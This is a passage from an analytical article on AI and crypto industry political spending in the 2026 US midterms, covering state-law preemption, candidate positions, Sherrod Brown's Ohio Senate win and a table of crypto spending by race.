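In Congress, AI money doesn't seem to have changed either party's position on preemption. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do," but Republicans had wanted that before Leading the Future existed. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's House AI commission, saw opposition in both parties to overriding state laws without replacing them with federal rules. Brad Carson of Public First Action noticed more AI bills and more discussion of them, but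 linked this to worries about powerful new models, not to campaign spending.

Some candidates took positions that AI donors would like, as Jace Yarbrough and Jesse Jackson Jr. did in op-eds. AI was a new subject for Jackson's district on Chicago's South Side. The candidates seem to have hoped for the donors' support more than they feared being attacked, and they may also have believed what they wrote.

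Others received help but still disagreed with their backers, as Byron Donalds did on state AI rules and David Cook of Texas did on data centers. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who had received money from all the top AI firms, supports data centers but told Birnbaum and Allison that the companies must explain how they will avoid burdening people. Leading the Future itself made the clearest change of position when it endorsed the New York and Illinois laws.

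A promise to refuse AI money would have limited force, as Cook found when he told Meta to stop helping him.

It is too early to say whether the members of Congress the groups supported will favor the groups in return. The new members take office in January 2027. A fair test would compare votes on a preemption bill between members who had an AI group's help and members who had similar earlier views but no such help.

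### Crypto's threat and the return of Sherrod Brown

The AI groups had copied a threat from the crypto industry that seemed to work. Crypto companies helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, and the crypto super PAC Fairshake claimed credit soon after the vote, saying "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate," according to White. Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar, and made progress on a broader bill that the industry wanted.

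The order of events fits the theory that senators feared Fairshake, but Republicans, who were generally friendlier to crypto, had also just won both chambers and the presidency. Some Democrats who supported the stablecoin law may have done so partly out of fear. Others may have wanted rules for a growing market or been grateful for Fairshake's help.

The threat of crypto spending was not enough to get the Clarity Act through the Senate, which blocked it in September 2026 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). The election was two months away, when that threat should have been most frightening. The bill would have set up a wider system of rules for digital assets, and The American Prospect called it the industry's biggest legislative priority. Senators knew how much the industry could spend against them, since it had moved at least $288 million toward the midterms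 by early March (White, *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*).

Brown then won a special election for Ohio's other Senate seat, even though crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him, about 60% more than in 2024. The table shows some of the industry's other large or closely watched election spending.

| Race | Crypto spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | $40 million for Jon Husted (R), $24 million against Brown (D) | Brown |
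| Nebraska Senate | $13.5 million against Dan Osborn (independent) | Pete Ricketts (R) |
| Illinois Senate, Democratic primary | $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton | Stratton, who also won in November |
| Kentucky Senate, Republican primary | Nearly $8 million for Andy Barr | Barr, who also won in November |
| Wisconsin 1 | Nearly $2 million for Bryan Steil (R) and against Mitchell Berman (D) | Berman |
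| Texas Senate | $1.4 million for Ken Paxton (R) and against James Talarico (D) | Talarico |

Crypto groups couldn't stop Brown, their best-known critic, from winning. Their failure to save Steil may be just as awkward for the industry, because he was one of their most useful allies and chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets.

Brown's two races suggest that Fairshake took too much credit in 2024. He lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a good year for Democrats, even though crypto spent more against him the second time. The ads may well have lost him votes in both elections, but politicians who thought $40 million had ended his career now have good reason to attribute his 2024 loss to the national mood. White concludes that much of the crypto industry's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its dominance, and that this dominance is now much weaker.

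That seems right about general elections and less certain about primaries. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it (64%) was on the winning side. Neither those wins nor Brown's victory settles whether the ads worked, but a cautious incumbent in a safe seat may not want to risk becoming a target. The groups had also spent only about $170 million of the roughly $260 million available to them, so they can threaten politicians again in 2028.

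### Why AI groups are harder to fear

AI groups posed a weaker threat to lawmakers than crypto did. They spent less than half as much on federal races and had not defeated a committee chair. Their only well-known target was Bores, and the winner of his primary had co-sponsored the same AI safety law.

Super PACs fighting strict AI laws faced organized opposition. A senator who angered crypto companies in 2024 couldn't expect help from a rival super PAC of similar size. In 2026, a legislator who writes a strict AI law can hope for help from Public First, and one who votes to override state laws may have to worry that the group will oppose them. Large AI companies also disagree with each other. When OpenAI and Anthropic both support a state safety bill, a legislator can vote for it without angering the whole industry.

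The biggest difference from crypto is that voters care about AI. The crypto industry's ads didn't try to convince anyone that crypto was important, as Semafor's *The year tech started losing* noted, and most voters had no strong views about stablecoins. A politician could therefore do what the industry wanted without losing much support at home. But AI is unpopular, so a candidate who sides with the industry gives opponents something to campaign on, as Darline Graham did in South Carolina.
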